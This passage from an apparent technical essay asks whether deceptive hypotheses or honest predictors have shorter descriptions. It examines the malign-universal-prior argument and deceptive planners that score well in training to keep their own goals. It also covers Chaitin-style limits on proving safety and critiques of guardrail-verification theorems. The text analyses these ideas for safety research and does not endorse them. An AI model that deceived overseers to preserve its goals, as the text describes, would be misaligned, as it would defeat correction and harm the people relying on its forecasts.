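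Christiano replied in the comments that the reasoners don't have to be certain, only more likely to hit on the output than an ordinary camera, whose builder wasn't thinking about the machine. If our physics were the Game of Life, the honest program would have to describe how to find one magnetised patch of a hard drive on a moving planet. The reasoners could write with the most energetic events in their universe or with clumps of matter the size of stars, and they could use many such channels at once. They needn't be very committed either, since a civilisation that attempts this with a probability of 1% adds only about 7 bits to s. Christiano conceded that the camera has one advantage because it exists earlier, when the universe has fewer interesting things to choose among.

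Cohen also proposed an honest competitor that takes the same shortcut by restricting the universal prior directly to data on which important decisions depend, without evolving any reasoners. Cohen's rough guesses add up to 96 bits for the route through reasoners and 30 for the direct program, which would make the direct program shorter by 66 bits. But the low ends of Cohen's ranges add up to 47 bits for the route through reasoners, and the direct program could take as many as 100. Christiano expected the route through reasoners to be shorter, because for any rule that finds important predictions there should be a simpler rule that finds signals a civilisation could build on purpose. Neither had a calculation to settle the disagreement.

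*Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?* (nostalgebraist, 2024) raises a different difficulty. No program can compute the universal prior, so the reasoners, who live inside a program, can at best simulate someone who uses an approximation of it. If that approximation is good enough to include the reasoners' own universe, their simulation contains a slower copy of itself. By the time the copy reaches the moment when the learner reads their message, that moment is long past in their own history. A practical approximation would also tend to avoid programs that run for a very long time before producing anything, such as the reasoners' universe. The reasoners could therefore understand the approximation, but they could influence only the true prior, which they could not understand well enough to benefit.

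One defender answered in the comments that people often influence processes they couldn't reproduce. An adviser competing with nine others for a government's trust can guess what the government looks for without reproducing it. Similarly, some chess programs play well even though they treat their opponents' distant moves as random. The defender also pointed to reflective oracles, idealised devices that answer questions about programs, including programs that consult the oracle itself. They avoid contradiction by sometimes answering at random. nostalgebraist objected that small approximation errors might compound at each level of simulation until the conclusion changes completely. Another commenter suspected that a message sent through a reflective oracle would be little better than noise. Neither side has a formal model, and until someone builds one, it seems fair to call this a serious gap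 in the argument rather than a refutation.

### Conditions on the two universes

*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (Wyeth, 2025) lists what would have to be true for the argument to work. It calls the reasoners' universe Adversaria and the learner's universe Predictoria. Adversaria must have simple laws, and intelligent life must evolve there. If the program had to spell out what intelligence is, it could use the same code to point at the learner directly. Life probably has to evolve fairly early as well, since a pointer to a very late time can be long. (Xu is less worried about this, because some enormous numbers have short descriptions and the reasoners could wait for a time that matches one.) The inhabitants must care a great deal about other universes and have vast computing power to spare, and they may also need to coordinate with rival manipulators. Predictoria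 must be computable, and preferably simple, yet its learner must somehow be able to reason about Adversaria.

Wyeth had thought that the argument failed because Adversaria's program also has to specify which planet to simulate, but conversations at a conference changed Wyeth's mind. Solomonoff's universal prior doesn't favor data from a sensor attached to a computer over data from the inside of a star, so the honest program needs extra bits to specify that its data come from a thinking being's surroundings. Adversaria's program doesn't need most of those bits, because Adversaria's inhabitants care only about places where someone makes decisions. It isn't clear to Wyeth whether this saves more bits than it takes to specify Adversaria's physics.

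A comment by Wei Dai, which Wyeth quotes, gives the simplest version of the comparison. In this version, both universes have the same laws, so that term cancels, and Adversaria runs a trillion physical reconstructions of Predictoria. If a pointer to one reconstruction is about as long as a pointer to the real planet, each reconstruction weighs about as much as the original, and together they far outweigh it. This would be a disaster for a learner that averages over hypotheses, even though the complexity gap would be close to zero. But the number of reconstructions is not enough by itself to produce this result, because singling out one of a trillion equally simple things takes about 40 bits, and in a self-delimiting language all the pointers into Adversaria together cannot have more weight than Adversaria itself.

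Wyeth concludes that the argument has no obvious logical flaw but that the universal prior probably isn't malign in practice. Adversaria would start with a modest advantage and lose weight each time a suitable moment passed without interference. But as with wrapped predictors, these moments run out very slowly, so the learner might have to account for possible interference for many years.

### A real effect that may not matter

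Steiner expected the calculation to favour ordinary physics and was surprised when it didn't. Steiner estimates that the two universes have laws of similar length, so the result depends on how long a description is needed to pick out the learner. If only one person in the universe consults the universal prior, "the person who consulted it" is a very short description, and the manipulators' program is shorter. If every similar observer consults it, that phrase no longer identifies one person, and the honest program is probably shorter. A user who stands out in some other way, such as the first person to base a momentous decision on the prior, would again be vulnerable to manipulation.

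But Steiner regards all this as a curiosity, because nobody has a device that computes the universal prior. The lack of such a device matters to the complexity gap because it affects the reasoners' motives, even though the lengths D(x) and H(x) are fixed numbers whether or not anyone can compute them. Nobody in another universe has a reason to copy ten years of flood records for a town where no one could ever consult the prior. For data like these, Christiano's route may not produce any deceptive hypothesis, and something else would have to determine the sign of the gap.

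Other civilisations might also undermine the scheme by exerting influence in opposite directions. Xu replies that weight falls exponentially with description length, so a single simple universe could dominate. Even a hundred equally matched universes could share the influence if each acted with 1% probability.

David Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, thinks description length is a distraction here. Suppose people build an extremely capable forecasting system and ask whether, in ten years, their president will approve of having gone to war with some aliens or of having given in to them. All the ordinary evidence suggests the president will approve of war. But short simulations of pivotal moments take little compute, so the system may estimate that most forecasters in its position are in simulations. If the likely simulators have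 values closer to the aliens', they can arrange for the simulated president to approve only of giving in. The system then forecasts that the president will approve of giving in, which is wrong outside the simulations. In this version, the system favours the simulation hypothesis because there are many simulations, rather than because a simulation has a short description, as in Christiano's version.

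If Matolcsi is right, a proven gap would not be enough, because the bad forecast comes from a system predicting as well as it can, and excluding longer rivals would not correct it. Matolcsi mostly blames the question. A mistake in the real world is vastly worse than one in a brief simulation, so people should have asked which choice has the higher expected value, not which is more likely to win approval. But Matolcsi doubts that the argument will have practical consequences any time soon.

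Some people think a better decision theory would remove the problem. A commenter on Wyeth's post suggested that an agent could firmly refuse to act as the simulators want, so they would have no reason to simulate it. Another commenter replied that every decision theory needs a description of the situation, which the agent gets from its prior. To the agent, a malign hypothesis is just a belief about how the world works, and the agent can't set a belief aside just because it might be malign. The reply seems right about a learner that only predicts, since it can't take any action to refuse. The people who read the forecasts could still refuse to be influenced by them, and if the reasoners foresaw this, fewer of them would bother. That would increase s by an amount nobody can estimate.

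### Planners with short goals

A more concrete argument that deceptive programs may be short concerns programs with an explicit goal and a method of planning, so it uses the structural definition of an optimizer, not the behavioural one. Hubinger and colleagues describe how such a program could come to score well on the training objective as a means of surviving with its own goal intact. Its goal has to extend beyond the next round of training, and it has to have a model of the fact that training selects for some objective and of roughly what that objective is.

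Almost any long-term goal will do for this purpose, whereas only the intended goal, or something close to it, makes a planner reliably honest. The deceptive planner can therefore use whichever goal is shortest. Let W be the length of the world model and S the length of the planning code, and suppose that both planners need the same amount of each. Their lengths are then roughly

honest planner: W + S + K(intended goal | world model)

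deceptive planner: W + S + K(shortest long-term goal | world model) + r,

where r covers any extra code for connecting the goal with training. If a good planner can work out that connection for itself, r is close to zero.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose that W and S together take 400 bits for the flood forecaster, the shortest long-term goal takes 10 bits, and r is 5. The deceptive planner then takes 415 bits. If the designers intended something like "protect the town in the way its residents would want", that goal might take 60 bits even with a good world model to refer to, and the honest planner would take 460. The gap between the two planners would be −45 bits, or odds of about 35 trillion to 1 in favour of the deceptive one.

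*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) gives both this argument and a reason to doubt that it applies to predictors. When both models already have a good picture of the world, the deceptive one is simpler only if the intended goal takes many more bits than a very simple long-term goal. This could well be true of most goals that people might want to instil. But the goal of predicting is itself short, "competitive with the simplest possible long-term goals", so an aligned predictor need not be longer than a deceptive model. If "predict the next symbol" takes 12 bits in the flood example, the honest planner takes 412 bits, 3 fewer than the deceptive one. A change of a few bits in any of the estimates would reverse the result.

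The comparison also leaves out honest predictors that have no goal. A program that calculates the river's height may not need any planning code, so it saves the bits that would specify a goal and up to S more. It saves less if it has to model people who plan, like the dam operators. The argument from simple goals is strongest when the designers want an agent that pursues something complicated, and rather weak when they want only forecasts.

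### The same behaviour with the opposite goal

The argument from simple goals relies on guesses about which goals are short. For a closely related problem, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that simplicity doesn't pick out the goal people would recognise as the right one. They consider an observer who knows exactly what a person would do in every situation and wants to infer what the person values. The observer has to split this behaviour, the policy π, into a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns any reward function into behaviour. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the policy if p(R) = π. The planner can be irrational to any degree, since real people make systematic mistakes.

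For any planner p, define the reversed planner −p as the one that does with each reward function what p would do with its opposite, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then

(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R) = π.

The reversed pair produces exactly the same behaviour as the original. It takes only a short, fixed piece of code to turn one pair into the other, and the same code turns it back, so their description lengths differ by at most a constant:

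|K(−p, −R) − K(p, R)| ≤ c.

Suppose the dam operators open the gates whenever the town is in danger. One explanation is that they want to protect the town and are good at it. Another is that they want to drown it and always choose the worst possible means. Both explanations predict every movement of the gates, so further observation can't distinguish them, and neither is much simpler than the other. An assistant that only forecasts what the operators will do can use either. But an assistant that infers their goal and pursues it competently will protect the town if it adopts the first explanation and flood it if it adopts the second.

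Some compatible pairs may be even simpler than the sensible one. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a planner that ignores its reward function and always follows π, paired with a reward of zero for everything. Another planner greedily takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and is paired with a reward of 1 for doing what π prescribes and 0 for anything else. Each pair contains little beyond the policy, and no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy, because running the planner on the reward function gives back the policy. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a realistic account of somebody's values and biases has to contain more. Their claims about complexity assume a reasonable programming language, since one could design a perverse language in which the sensible pair is a single symbol. They note that "reasonable" has no settled definition.

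The theorem shows that a preference for short descriptions cannot be relied on to find the intended goal on its own. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs additional assumptions about what people value or how they reason, and that behaviour alone can never supply them. The theorem doesn't show that a deceptive hypothesis can be shorter than an honest predictor, because the two readings agree about everything the operators will ever do, whereas a deceptive hypothesis eventually makes a false prediction.

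None of these arguments proves that the complexity gap is positive or negative. Finding a short deceptive program for a particular data stream would not by itself prove the gap negative, because an honest predictor might be even shorter.

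## Can an algorithm or a formal proof certify a lower bound?

Showing that the gap is positive requires ruling out short deceptive hypotheses, and showing that it is negative requires ruling out short honest predictors. Both require lower bounds on program length. The best-understood bounds of this kind concern K(x), the length of the shortest program that prints x and stops. An algorithm that computed K would produce such a bound for any x, but no such algorithm exists. The argument that proves this also limits what a formal theory can prove.

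### Why no algorithm computes K

Shen's procedure runs every candidate program for longer and longer, so it approaches K(x) from above and reaches it at some unknown stage. Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff (2004), in *Is Randomness "native" to Computer Science?*, show that knowing m, the number of strings with complexity at most n bits, would be enough to determine which strings are more complex than that. Given m, one could run the procedure until it had found programs of at most n bits for m different strings. Every other string must then have complexity greater than n bits. The number m has at most n + 1 bits, but no algorithm computes it for every n.

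The obstacle is a version of Berry's paradox, which Bertrand Russell published in 1908 and credited to an Oxford librarian. *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective* (Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff, 2008) states it for strings of bits. Consider the first string, in dictionary order, that no description shorter than 1,000 bits picks out. The paper's English sentence defining this string has 106 characters, or 742 bits in a standard seven-bit code, so it is itself a description shorter than 1,000 bits. The contradiction arises because the word "description" is vague. If a description has to be a program for a fixed machine, the paradox becomes a proof.

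Suppose that an algorithm g produces lower bounds on K. It may fail to answer for most strings, but whenever it gives a value for x, that value is at most K(x). Suppose also that its values grow without limit. Then the following program finishes for every number n:

run g on all strings until it gives some string a value above n, then print that string.

(Some of the runs may never end, so the program works on all of them in turn, a few steps at a time.) Let x be the string that it prints. The program consists of g, a few fixed instructions and the number n. The fixed parts take some number of bits c, and n takes about 2 log n bits in a form that marks its own end. Therefore

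n < g(x) ≤ K(x) ≤ c + 2 log n.

This is false for large n, because n grows much faster than its logarithm. So g cannot grow without limit, and every computable lower bound on K has a fixed ceiling that holds for all strings. K has no such ceiling, because only finitely many programs are shorter than any given length, so K is not computable.

Choosing convenient data doesn't help. The 2004 paper by Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff proves the same result when g has to handle only the strings in some infinite computable set, one whose members an algorithm can recognise. All possible river records in a fixed format form such a set. Compression software can't certify a lower bound either, because its failure to shorten a file doesn't prove that the file has no short description. Such software finds almost no pattern in the digits of pi, yet a short program can print a million of them.

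### Testing programs one at a time

One could try to show that no deceptive hypothesis has fewer than 510 bits without using K, by listing every shorter program and testing each for deception. This requires a test that works on any program. Rice proved in 1953 that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has a given property, if the property depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs and some programs have it while others lack it.

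Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, explain the idea with a model built so that its verifier gives the wrong answer, a construction that is easy to adapt to deception. Suppose an algorithm V takes any program and always answers correctly whether it is a deceptive hypothesis for the flood records x. Let h be an honest predictor, and write a new program that obtains its own code, which any program can do by a standard trick, and runs V on it. If V answers "not deceptive", the program prints x and then forecasts "no flood" forever, which is harmful when the next flood comes. If V answers "deceptive", the program follows h forever. V is wrong in both cases, so no such algorithm exists.

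Rice's theorem rules out a general test, but people can still prove things about individual programs. For example, you can see from its code that the program "print x, then 'no flood' forever" is deceptive if a flood is coming. The theorem also doesn't rule out a proof that covers every program shorter than 510 bits. There are finitely many such programs, so a table with the right answer for each one exists, and somebody might be able to prove that a particular table is correct.

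Rice's theorem also covers only properties of a program's behaviour. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) gives an example of a structural property that an algorithm can easily check, namely whether a machine's description has at most 100 states. A structural definition of deception might therefore fall outside the theorem if it were exact enough to check in the code, though it would still miss some dangerous programs.

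### Every system and the one that people build

Some recent papers draw much larger conclusions from results of this kind. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, cites Agarwal's proof that no algorithm can decide a non-trivial alignment property for systems that can run arbitrary programs. He also cites a proof by Alfonseca and colleagues that no algorithm can always decide, while such a system is running, whether an action will cause harm. He concedes that these are worst-case results and that some restricted systems may be easy to verify. Given that concession, the theorems don't support his heading "Alignment is not solvable." They show that no single procedure can check every system, but a developer needs to check only one and can choose one that is easy to check. Similarly, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it eventually stops, yet programmers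 write loops every day that they can prove will stop.

Melo and colleagues draw this distinction. They propose building systems from parts and operations already proved safe, so that every combination is safe too. If a system always stops and its input has a fixed length of L bits, one can in principle check all 2^L inputs, though this takes far too long unless L is small. A faster method is to run each output through a "judge", a program that checks whether the output is acceptable, and replace any rejected output with a safe default. The combined system then always satisfies the judge. A judge for a flood forecaster would be hard to write, because it would have to recognise a false "no flood" before the flood, and a program that could do this would already be a good forecaster.

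Gumbau Mezquita accepts that exhaustive search can check a fixed, finite system, but argues that a certificate cannot last if the system keeps modifying itself. His theorem is that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether the next modification will preserve safety. He states as a corollary that an algorithm can certify lasting safety only for a system whose behaviour eventually stops changing, but this doesn't follow from the theorem. For example, a forecaster could change one setting each year, cycling forever through a hundred safe values. Its behaviour would never settle, but a short induction would prove that every version is safe.

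We cannot avoid the problem this way when proving a description-length lower bound, because the bound is a claim about every program below a certain length, and nobody can choose which programs those are.

### Chaitin's theorem

A clever mathematician might still prove a lower bound on K(x) for one particular x, using an argument that no algorithm could apply to strings in general. In the early 1970s, Gregory Chaitin showed that such proofs also have a ceiling. Let T be a sound theory, such as standard arithmetic or set theory, whose proofs a machine can list one by one. For any number n, consider this program:

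list the proofs of T until one establishes "K(x) > n" for some string x, then print x.

This is the earlier search with proofs in place of the values of g. The program needs c_T bits for the rules of T and the search, and about 2 log n bits for n. If it ever finds such a proof, it prints x, so K(x) is at most c_T + 2 log n. But T is sound and has proved that K(x) is greater than n, so

n < c_T + 2 log n.

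Suppose c_T is 5,000 bits. For n = 5,025, the right-hand side is 5,000 + 24.6, which is less than n, so T cannot prove "K(x) > 5,025" for any string x. The same holds for every larger n. A search for such a proof would never end. The Chaitin bound of this theory is about 5,025 bits.

Shen's rough estimate is that the bound is no more than 100,000 bits for most natural choices of theory and machine. If you toss a coin a million times and write down the results, you get one of 2^1,000,000 possible strings. Fewer than 2^100,001 of these have a complexity of 100,000 bits or less, so the chance of getting one of them is below 2^−899,999. Your string is therefore practically certain to have a complexity above 100,000 bits, but neither arithmetic nor set theory can prove that it does.

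The theorem holds even without assuming soundness. *On Constructivity and the Rosser Property* (Salehi and Seraji, 2016) proves it for any consistent theory that contains a little arithmetic. If K(x) is at most n, then some program of length at most n prints x, and the theory can prove this with a step-by-step record of the program's run. If the theory also proved "K(x) > n", it would contradict itself. Every lower bound that such a theory proves is therefore true, which is all Chaitin's argument requires.

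They also show that an algorithm can calculate a suitable bound from a description of the theory, but that no algorithm can find a string whose complexity exceeds it. Suppose an algorithm could name such a string for any theory of this kind. One could start with a weak, sound theory of arithmetic, add the true statement that the named string's complexity exceeds the bound as an axiom, and repeat this forever. Together, the axioms would form a sound theory that a machine could list and that would prove arbitrarily high lower bounds, which contradicts Chaitin's theorem. A long enough series of coin flips, however, almost always produces a string whose complexity exceeds the bound.

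This suggests a way round the theorem. One could toss the coin a million times, call the result x, and adopt "K(x) > 100,000" as a new axiom, with practically no risk of error. This makes the theory itself more complex, as Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff explain in their 2008 survey. Chaitin proved that a theory's bound is at most the length of the shortest program that lists its theorems, plus a constant that depends on the universal machine. A theory can therefore prove that a string has high complexity only if the theory is itself about that complex. The new axiom has x written out in it, so any program that lists the enlarged theory's theorems must contain the information in x.

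More computing power doesn't raise the limit on provable lower bounds. *What AI Cannot Solve* (2026), which discusses such limits in cryptography, notes that a faster search cannot find a proof that doesn't exist under the given rules. It also warns that these limits concern all inputs or a particular proof system, so an individual case may still have a solution.

### From K(x) to deceptive programs

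Chaitin's theorem is about programs that print x and stop, whereas a certificate for the gap is about deceptive hypotheses. A short derivation connects the two. Take the shortest program that prints x, and change it so that it then forecasts "no flood" for ever instead of stopping. This adds some number of bits d, which does not depend on x. If a flood comes later, the changed program is a deceptive hypothesis that fits x. The shortest deceptive hypothesis can be no longer than this one, so

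D(x) ≤ K(x) + d.

Suppose T proves that every deceptive hypothesis that fits x is longer than n bits. Together with the inequality, this proves that K(x) is greater than n − d. If the Chaitin bound is 5,025 and d is 20, T therefore cannot prove the statement about deceptive hypotheses for any n of 5,045 or more.

This derivation has a weak point, because to combine the two statements T has to prove that the changed program is deceptive, which means proving that a flood will come. Running Chaitin's argument directly avoids the problem. It uses a program that lists the proofs of T until one establishes, for some x, that every deceptive hypothesis that fits x is longer than 6,000 bits. The program then prints that x and forecasts "no flood" forever. It is about 5,045 bits long, with 5,000 for the search, about 25 for the number 6,000 and 20 for the false forecasts. If it found a proof, and a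 flood did follow the records x, the program would itself be a deceptive hypothesis that fits x, and it would be nearly 1,000 bits too short for the theorem to be true. A sound theory therefore has no such proof, whether or not it can prove anything about floods.

This undermines the most obvious plan for a certificate, which is to exhibit an honest predictor and then prove that every deceptive hypothesis is longer. The theorem does not rule out such a proof for an honest predictor of 400 bits, but a predictor of 6,000 bits would require a lower bound that T cannot prove, even if it is true. By Shen's estimate, the plan fails in ordinary mathematics for any honest predictor much longer than 100,000 bits, or 12.5 kilobytes.

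A large gap cannot be proved either, for the same reason. The length of an honest predictor, H(x), cannot be negative, so a proof that D(x) − H(x) is at least g also proves that D(x) is at least g, and g cannot be much above the Chaitin bound. But wrapping already limits the gap to far less than that, 30 bits in the flood example. Chaitin's theorem matters more for absolute lower bounds on D(x), which can be true but unprovable.

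### Comparing two unknown lengths

A small gap between D(x) and H(x) might still be provable, because a proof can compare two quantities without establishing the size of either. For example, let xx be the string x written twice. Short programs can convert x to xx and back, so K(x) and K(xx) differ by at most a constant. This holds for every x, including strings so complex that no theory could prove a useful lower bound on K(x) or K(xx).

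The rule considered earlier would turn every deceptive hypothesis that fits x into a shorter honest predictor, so it would prove a gap in the same way. Chaitin's theorem doesn't exclude such a rule, because a one-bit gap doesn't imply a large lower bound on either length.

However, no such rule can work for every x under the behavioural definition. As with the single dry year, a short deceptive program can fit any records that are short compared with the process behind them. Suppose that the shortest correct description of the river takes 500 bits and that an honest predictor has to forecast the river correctly, so H(x) is 500. After 50 days, the program "print these 50 symbols, then 'no flood' for ever" needs 50 bits for the symbols, about 12 to mark where they end, and 20 for the rest. That makes 82 bits, so the gap is at most 82 − 500 = −418. The rule would have to turn this program into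 an honest predictor of 81 bits or fewer, but the shortest honest predictor has 500.

Restricting the rule to long records doesn't fix it. If it applied only after a million days, it would still fail for a river whose shortest description took ten million bits, because a program that lists a million symbols and then makes false forecasts needs only slightly more than a million bits.

Requiring a deceptive program to have goals doesn't help much either. After printing x, the program could start a planner like the one in Cohen and colleagues' theorem. The planner's code does not grow with the length of x if running time is not penalized. A stricter definition could require that the program's goal explain its good behaviour before the trigger. That would exclude "print x, then plan", but also many programs that do just as much harm.

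More data from the same river do eventually help. Only finitely many programs have 500 bits or fewer, and each one that ever makes a false forecast has a first day on which it does so. Once the last of those days has passed, no deceptive program of 500 bits or fewer still fits the records, so the gap is at least one bit. But the argument doesn't give the date, and by then each of these programs could already have done harm. A rule that works on the records people have would need some assumption about the process behind them, for instance that its description is much shorter than the records. It would still have to deal with short programs like the simulated universes in Christiano's argument, which might fit the records for a very long time before they fail.

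### Complexity and compliance

Some writers on AI safety have used Chaitin's theorem to argue that people cannot verify safety. Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, considers guardrails, the filters that block unacceptable requests to a language model. According to his main theorem, no checker can verify every truth about the blocked requests. From this he concludes that some harmful requests will get past any policy.

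The true statement in Vassilev's proof is "every algorithm that outputs x is of length > n", where x is a request. This means K(x) > n, and the proof is essentially Chaitin's. It shows that a checker cannot establish how complex certain requests are, but a filter can block a request without establishing its complexity. In fact, the proof takes x from the set of requests that are unacceptable under the policy and already blocked. The theorem would hold even for a filter that refused every request, and nothing would get past that filter. Vassilev also describes many attacks that get past real filters, often by exploiting ambiguous language, and these are much better evidence for his conclusion than the theorem is.

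Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, builds on Vassilev's work and states the claim more exactly. A string x encodes an input to an AI system, the system's output and a policy. The statement P(x) means that the output complies with the policy. Hasan assumes that a fixed fraction of all strings comply, at infinitely many lengths, and correctly infers that some compliant strings have very high complexity. The main theorem is that for all large enough n, a sound theory cannot prove any statement of the form

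P(x) and K(x) > n.

The proof of this is sound. It is Chaitin's proof with a search for the combined statement instead of "K(x) > n" alone. But Hasan then states a corollary, without a separate proof, that no fixed verifier can certify all the compliant strings above any given complexity. This doesn't follow, because a theory has to prove both parts of a combined statement, and for large n it can't prove the second part, whatever the first part is. For example, arithmetic can't prove "2 + 2 = 4 and K(x) > n" for large n, even though it can prove that 2 + 2 = 4.

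A simple policy shows that the corollary is false as a general claim. Let a string comply if its first bit is 1. Half of all strings of any given length comply, so Hasan's assumption holds. Any reasonable theory can prove that a given string complies from its first bit, however complex the rest is. The same is true of more realistic policies. Suppose a flood system must issue a warning whenever the river gauge reads above five metres, and its input also includes a noisy camera picture of a million bits. The picture may make the complexity of x far too high for any theory to establish. But proving compliance only requires comparing the gauge reading with five metres and checking whether the system issued a warning.

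The same holds whenever an algorithm can check the policy, because a record of the check can serve as the proof. Hasan's examples include minimum stopping distances for vehicles, which a computer can check once the rule is exact. For some other policies, any sound theory will fail to prove some of the compliant cases. One example is a rule that every server program the system writes must run for ever. No algorithm can list exactly the programs that run for ever, so a sound theory must miss some of them. This difficulty comes from the rule itself and does not depend on K.

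Hasan recommends that AI systems attach to each output a proof of compliance that a fixed checker can verify. The proposal is sensible, and the theorem does not rule it out. But if the corollary were true, some compliant outputs of high complexity would have no proof that the checker could accept, so the proposal would fail in the cases it is meant to handle.

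## How much depends on the choice of programming language?

Every length so far, from the 500 bits of the honest flood predictor to the 5,025 bits of the Chaitin bound, is measured on one fixed universal machine. On another machine, or equivalently in another programming language, the same predictor might take 300 bits or 3,000. Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Chaitin each proved in the 1960s that there is a limit to how much changing the machine can change these lengths. The limit is small compared with the complexity of a very long string, but it can be far larger than the few bits that separate an honest program from a deceptive one.

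### The invariance theorem

Write K_U(x) for the complexity of x on a universal machine U, and K_V(x) for its complexity on another universal machine V. The invariance theorem states that there is a number c, the invariance constant, such that

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c for every string x.

The proof uses a compiler, which here means a program for one machine that reads a program written for the other and does what that other machine would do with it. Suppose a compiler on U for V's programs is a bits long. Putting it in front of V's shortest program for x gives a program for U that prints x, so K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + a. A compiler of b bits in the other direction gives K_V(x) ≤ K_U(x) + b, so c can be the larger of a and b. The same two compilers work for every string, so c does not depend on x.

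Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, applies the theorem to real languages. The lengths of the shortest LISP and Python programs for a string never differ by more than a fixed number of bits. The theorem requires machines that accept each other's programs unchanged once the compiler is in place. Bédard describes a universal machine that requires each program to be rewritten as a long row of ones, and for such a machine no constant bounds the difference in length.

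If a string has a complexity of a million bits and each compiler takes 2,000 bits, changing the machine alters the complexity by at most 0.2%. Bédard therefore treats the constant as irrelevant for long enough strings. The complexity gap is different because it is a difference between two lengths, and each of them can shift. A compiled program prints what the original printed, so it is honest or deceptive exactly when the original was. Applying the theorem to the shortest program of each kind gives

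(D_U − H_U) − (a + b) ≤ D_V − H_V ≤ (D_U − H_U) + (a + b),

where the subscripts show which machine measures the length. With compilers of 2,000 bits each, a gap of 10 bits on U guarantees only that the gap on V lies between −3,990 and 4,010. Two thousand bits is not much, either: it is about 250 characters of code.

Ten more years of river records would not narrow this range, because the compilers stay the same length.

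### A machine with a deceptive program built in

*Stationary Algorithmic Probability* (Müller, 2010) shows that the dependence can be drastic. Suppose a million coin tosses produce a string s. An ordinary machine given random input prints s with a probability of about 2^−1,000,000. A second machine prints s if its input starts with 0. If the input starts with 1, it removes the 1 and runs the rest as the ordinary machine would. The second machine is universal because it can still run every program, but it prints s more than half the time when given random input.

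The same construction works with a deceptive program d in place of s. On input "0" the new machine does what d does, and every other program gets a leading 1. In the flood example, d shrinks from 510 bits to 1 and the honest predictor h grows from 500 to 501. The universal prior for this machine favours d over h by 2^500 to 1, though someone could equally well build in h instead.

| Machine | Shortest honest predictor | Shortest deceptive hypothesis | Gap |
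|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 500 bits | 510 bits | 10 bits |
| With d built in | 501 bits | 1 bit | −500 bits |
| With h built in | 1 bit | 511 bits | 510 bits |

So even the sign of the gap depends on the machine. The gap in the last row can exceed the 30-bit limit from wrapping because that limit includes a constant that depends on the machine. On the machine with h built in, the constant is nearly 500 bits, because no short instruction lets a longer program call h and a wrapped copy has to spell out h in full. If the designers added an instruction for calling h, wrapping would again add only a few bits, and the gap would fall back to a few dozen bits.

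The example rules out a proof that works for every language, but a certificate may still be possible, since a learner uses one machine and a proof about that machine would be enough. The argument that deception needs extra machinery doesn't refer to any particular language, so if it were valid as it stands, it would also apply to the machine with d built in, where its conclusion is wrong by 500 bits. A sound proof therefore has to use some fact about the language used to measure length.

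### Whether data wash out the choice

Rathmanner and Hutter argue that the choice of machine matters only when the data are short. For any short string x and any continuation of it, some machine predicts that continuation, but as x grows, the predictions stop depending on the machine. They also suggest putting prior knowledge before the data, even all of science in the extreme case, so that the learner never starts from a short string.

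*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth 2022) sets out this reply and the theorem behind it. Because compilers have a fixed length, each universal prior gives every string at least a fixed fraction of the weight that any other universal prior gives it. A standard result about Bayesian learners then implies that, as two learners with such priors see more of the same data, their greatest disagreement about any future event almost surely shrinks to zero. The number of wrong predictions that Solomonoff's learner makes on a computable sequence is also limited to a fixed multiple of the sequence's complexity, so a change of machine adds at most a constant to that limit.

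This is a good reply for forecasting in general, but it allows the error that matters here. Suppose the learner runs on the machine with d built in, and d's trigger comes after ten years. The learner forecasts correctly for ten years, makes one disastrous forecast, and drops d. One error is an excellent result by the theorem's standard. Prior knowledge doesn't help much either, because although it would rule out crude programs that contradict known science, if h reproduces all of science, so does a copy of h that changes its behaviour next year.

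Neth's main objection is that the reply also fails for any learner that people could build. Nobody can compute a universal prior, so a real learner has to use a computable approximation, and two approximations need not converge. This follows from an argument that Hilary Putnam published in 1963. For any computable predictor, we can construct a sequence in which the predictor gave each new symbol a probability of at most one half. An algorithm can generate this sequence, because the predictor is itself an algorithm. Yet the predictor never does better than guessing on it, and gives the whole sequence a probability of zero.

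A second approximation may give that sequence a positive probability and have a blind spot elsewhere. The two then disagree about which sequences are possible, so the convergence theorem no longer covers them. Neth cites a later theorem by Nielsen and Stewart, which implies that one of the two must then assign a positive probability to shared evidence driving them towards total disagreement. One could allow only approximations with the same blind spots, but that would rule out some computable patterns in advance, and Solomonoff's theory was meant to avoid such assumptions.

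### An agent that never tests its fears

The choice of machine can do lasting damage to a learner that also acts. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) studies AIXI, Hutter's model of an ideal agent that picks the actions with the highest expected reward under a universal prior over environments. Rewards lie between 0 and 1.

For any computable policy, such as "never open the dam's gates", and a small number ε, Leike and Hutter construct a prior they call dogmatic. It puts most of its weight on an environment that behaves like the ordinary universal mixture as long as the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever once the agent deviates. The ordinary mixture gets the remaining share, ε/(1 + ε). The result is still a universal prior, with some weight on every computable environment.

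As long as the agent obeys, the threatening environment makes the same predictions as the ordinary mixture, so no observation can count against it. The agent expects to earn at most ε/(1 + ε) from disobeying, which is less than ε, so it follows the policy whenever it expects obedience to earn more than ε. If ε is 0.01, the agent leaves the gates shut unless it expects almost no reward for doing so. In another example, the policy is to predict every third bit of a sequence correctly. An agent with that dogma gets a third of the bits right, while tossing a coin would get half.

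A threat that the agent never tests resembles a trigger that hasn't fired, since in both cases the dangerous hypothesis has so far made the same predictions as its competitors. But the result doesn't apply to a learner that only makes predictions. AIXI still learns to predict the consequences of the policy it follows, and mispredicts what would happen if it took the actions it avoids. Extra exploration would correct this, but the known remedy has the agent take actions that it expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

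### The search for a neutral machine

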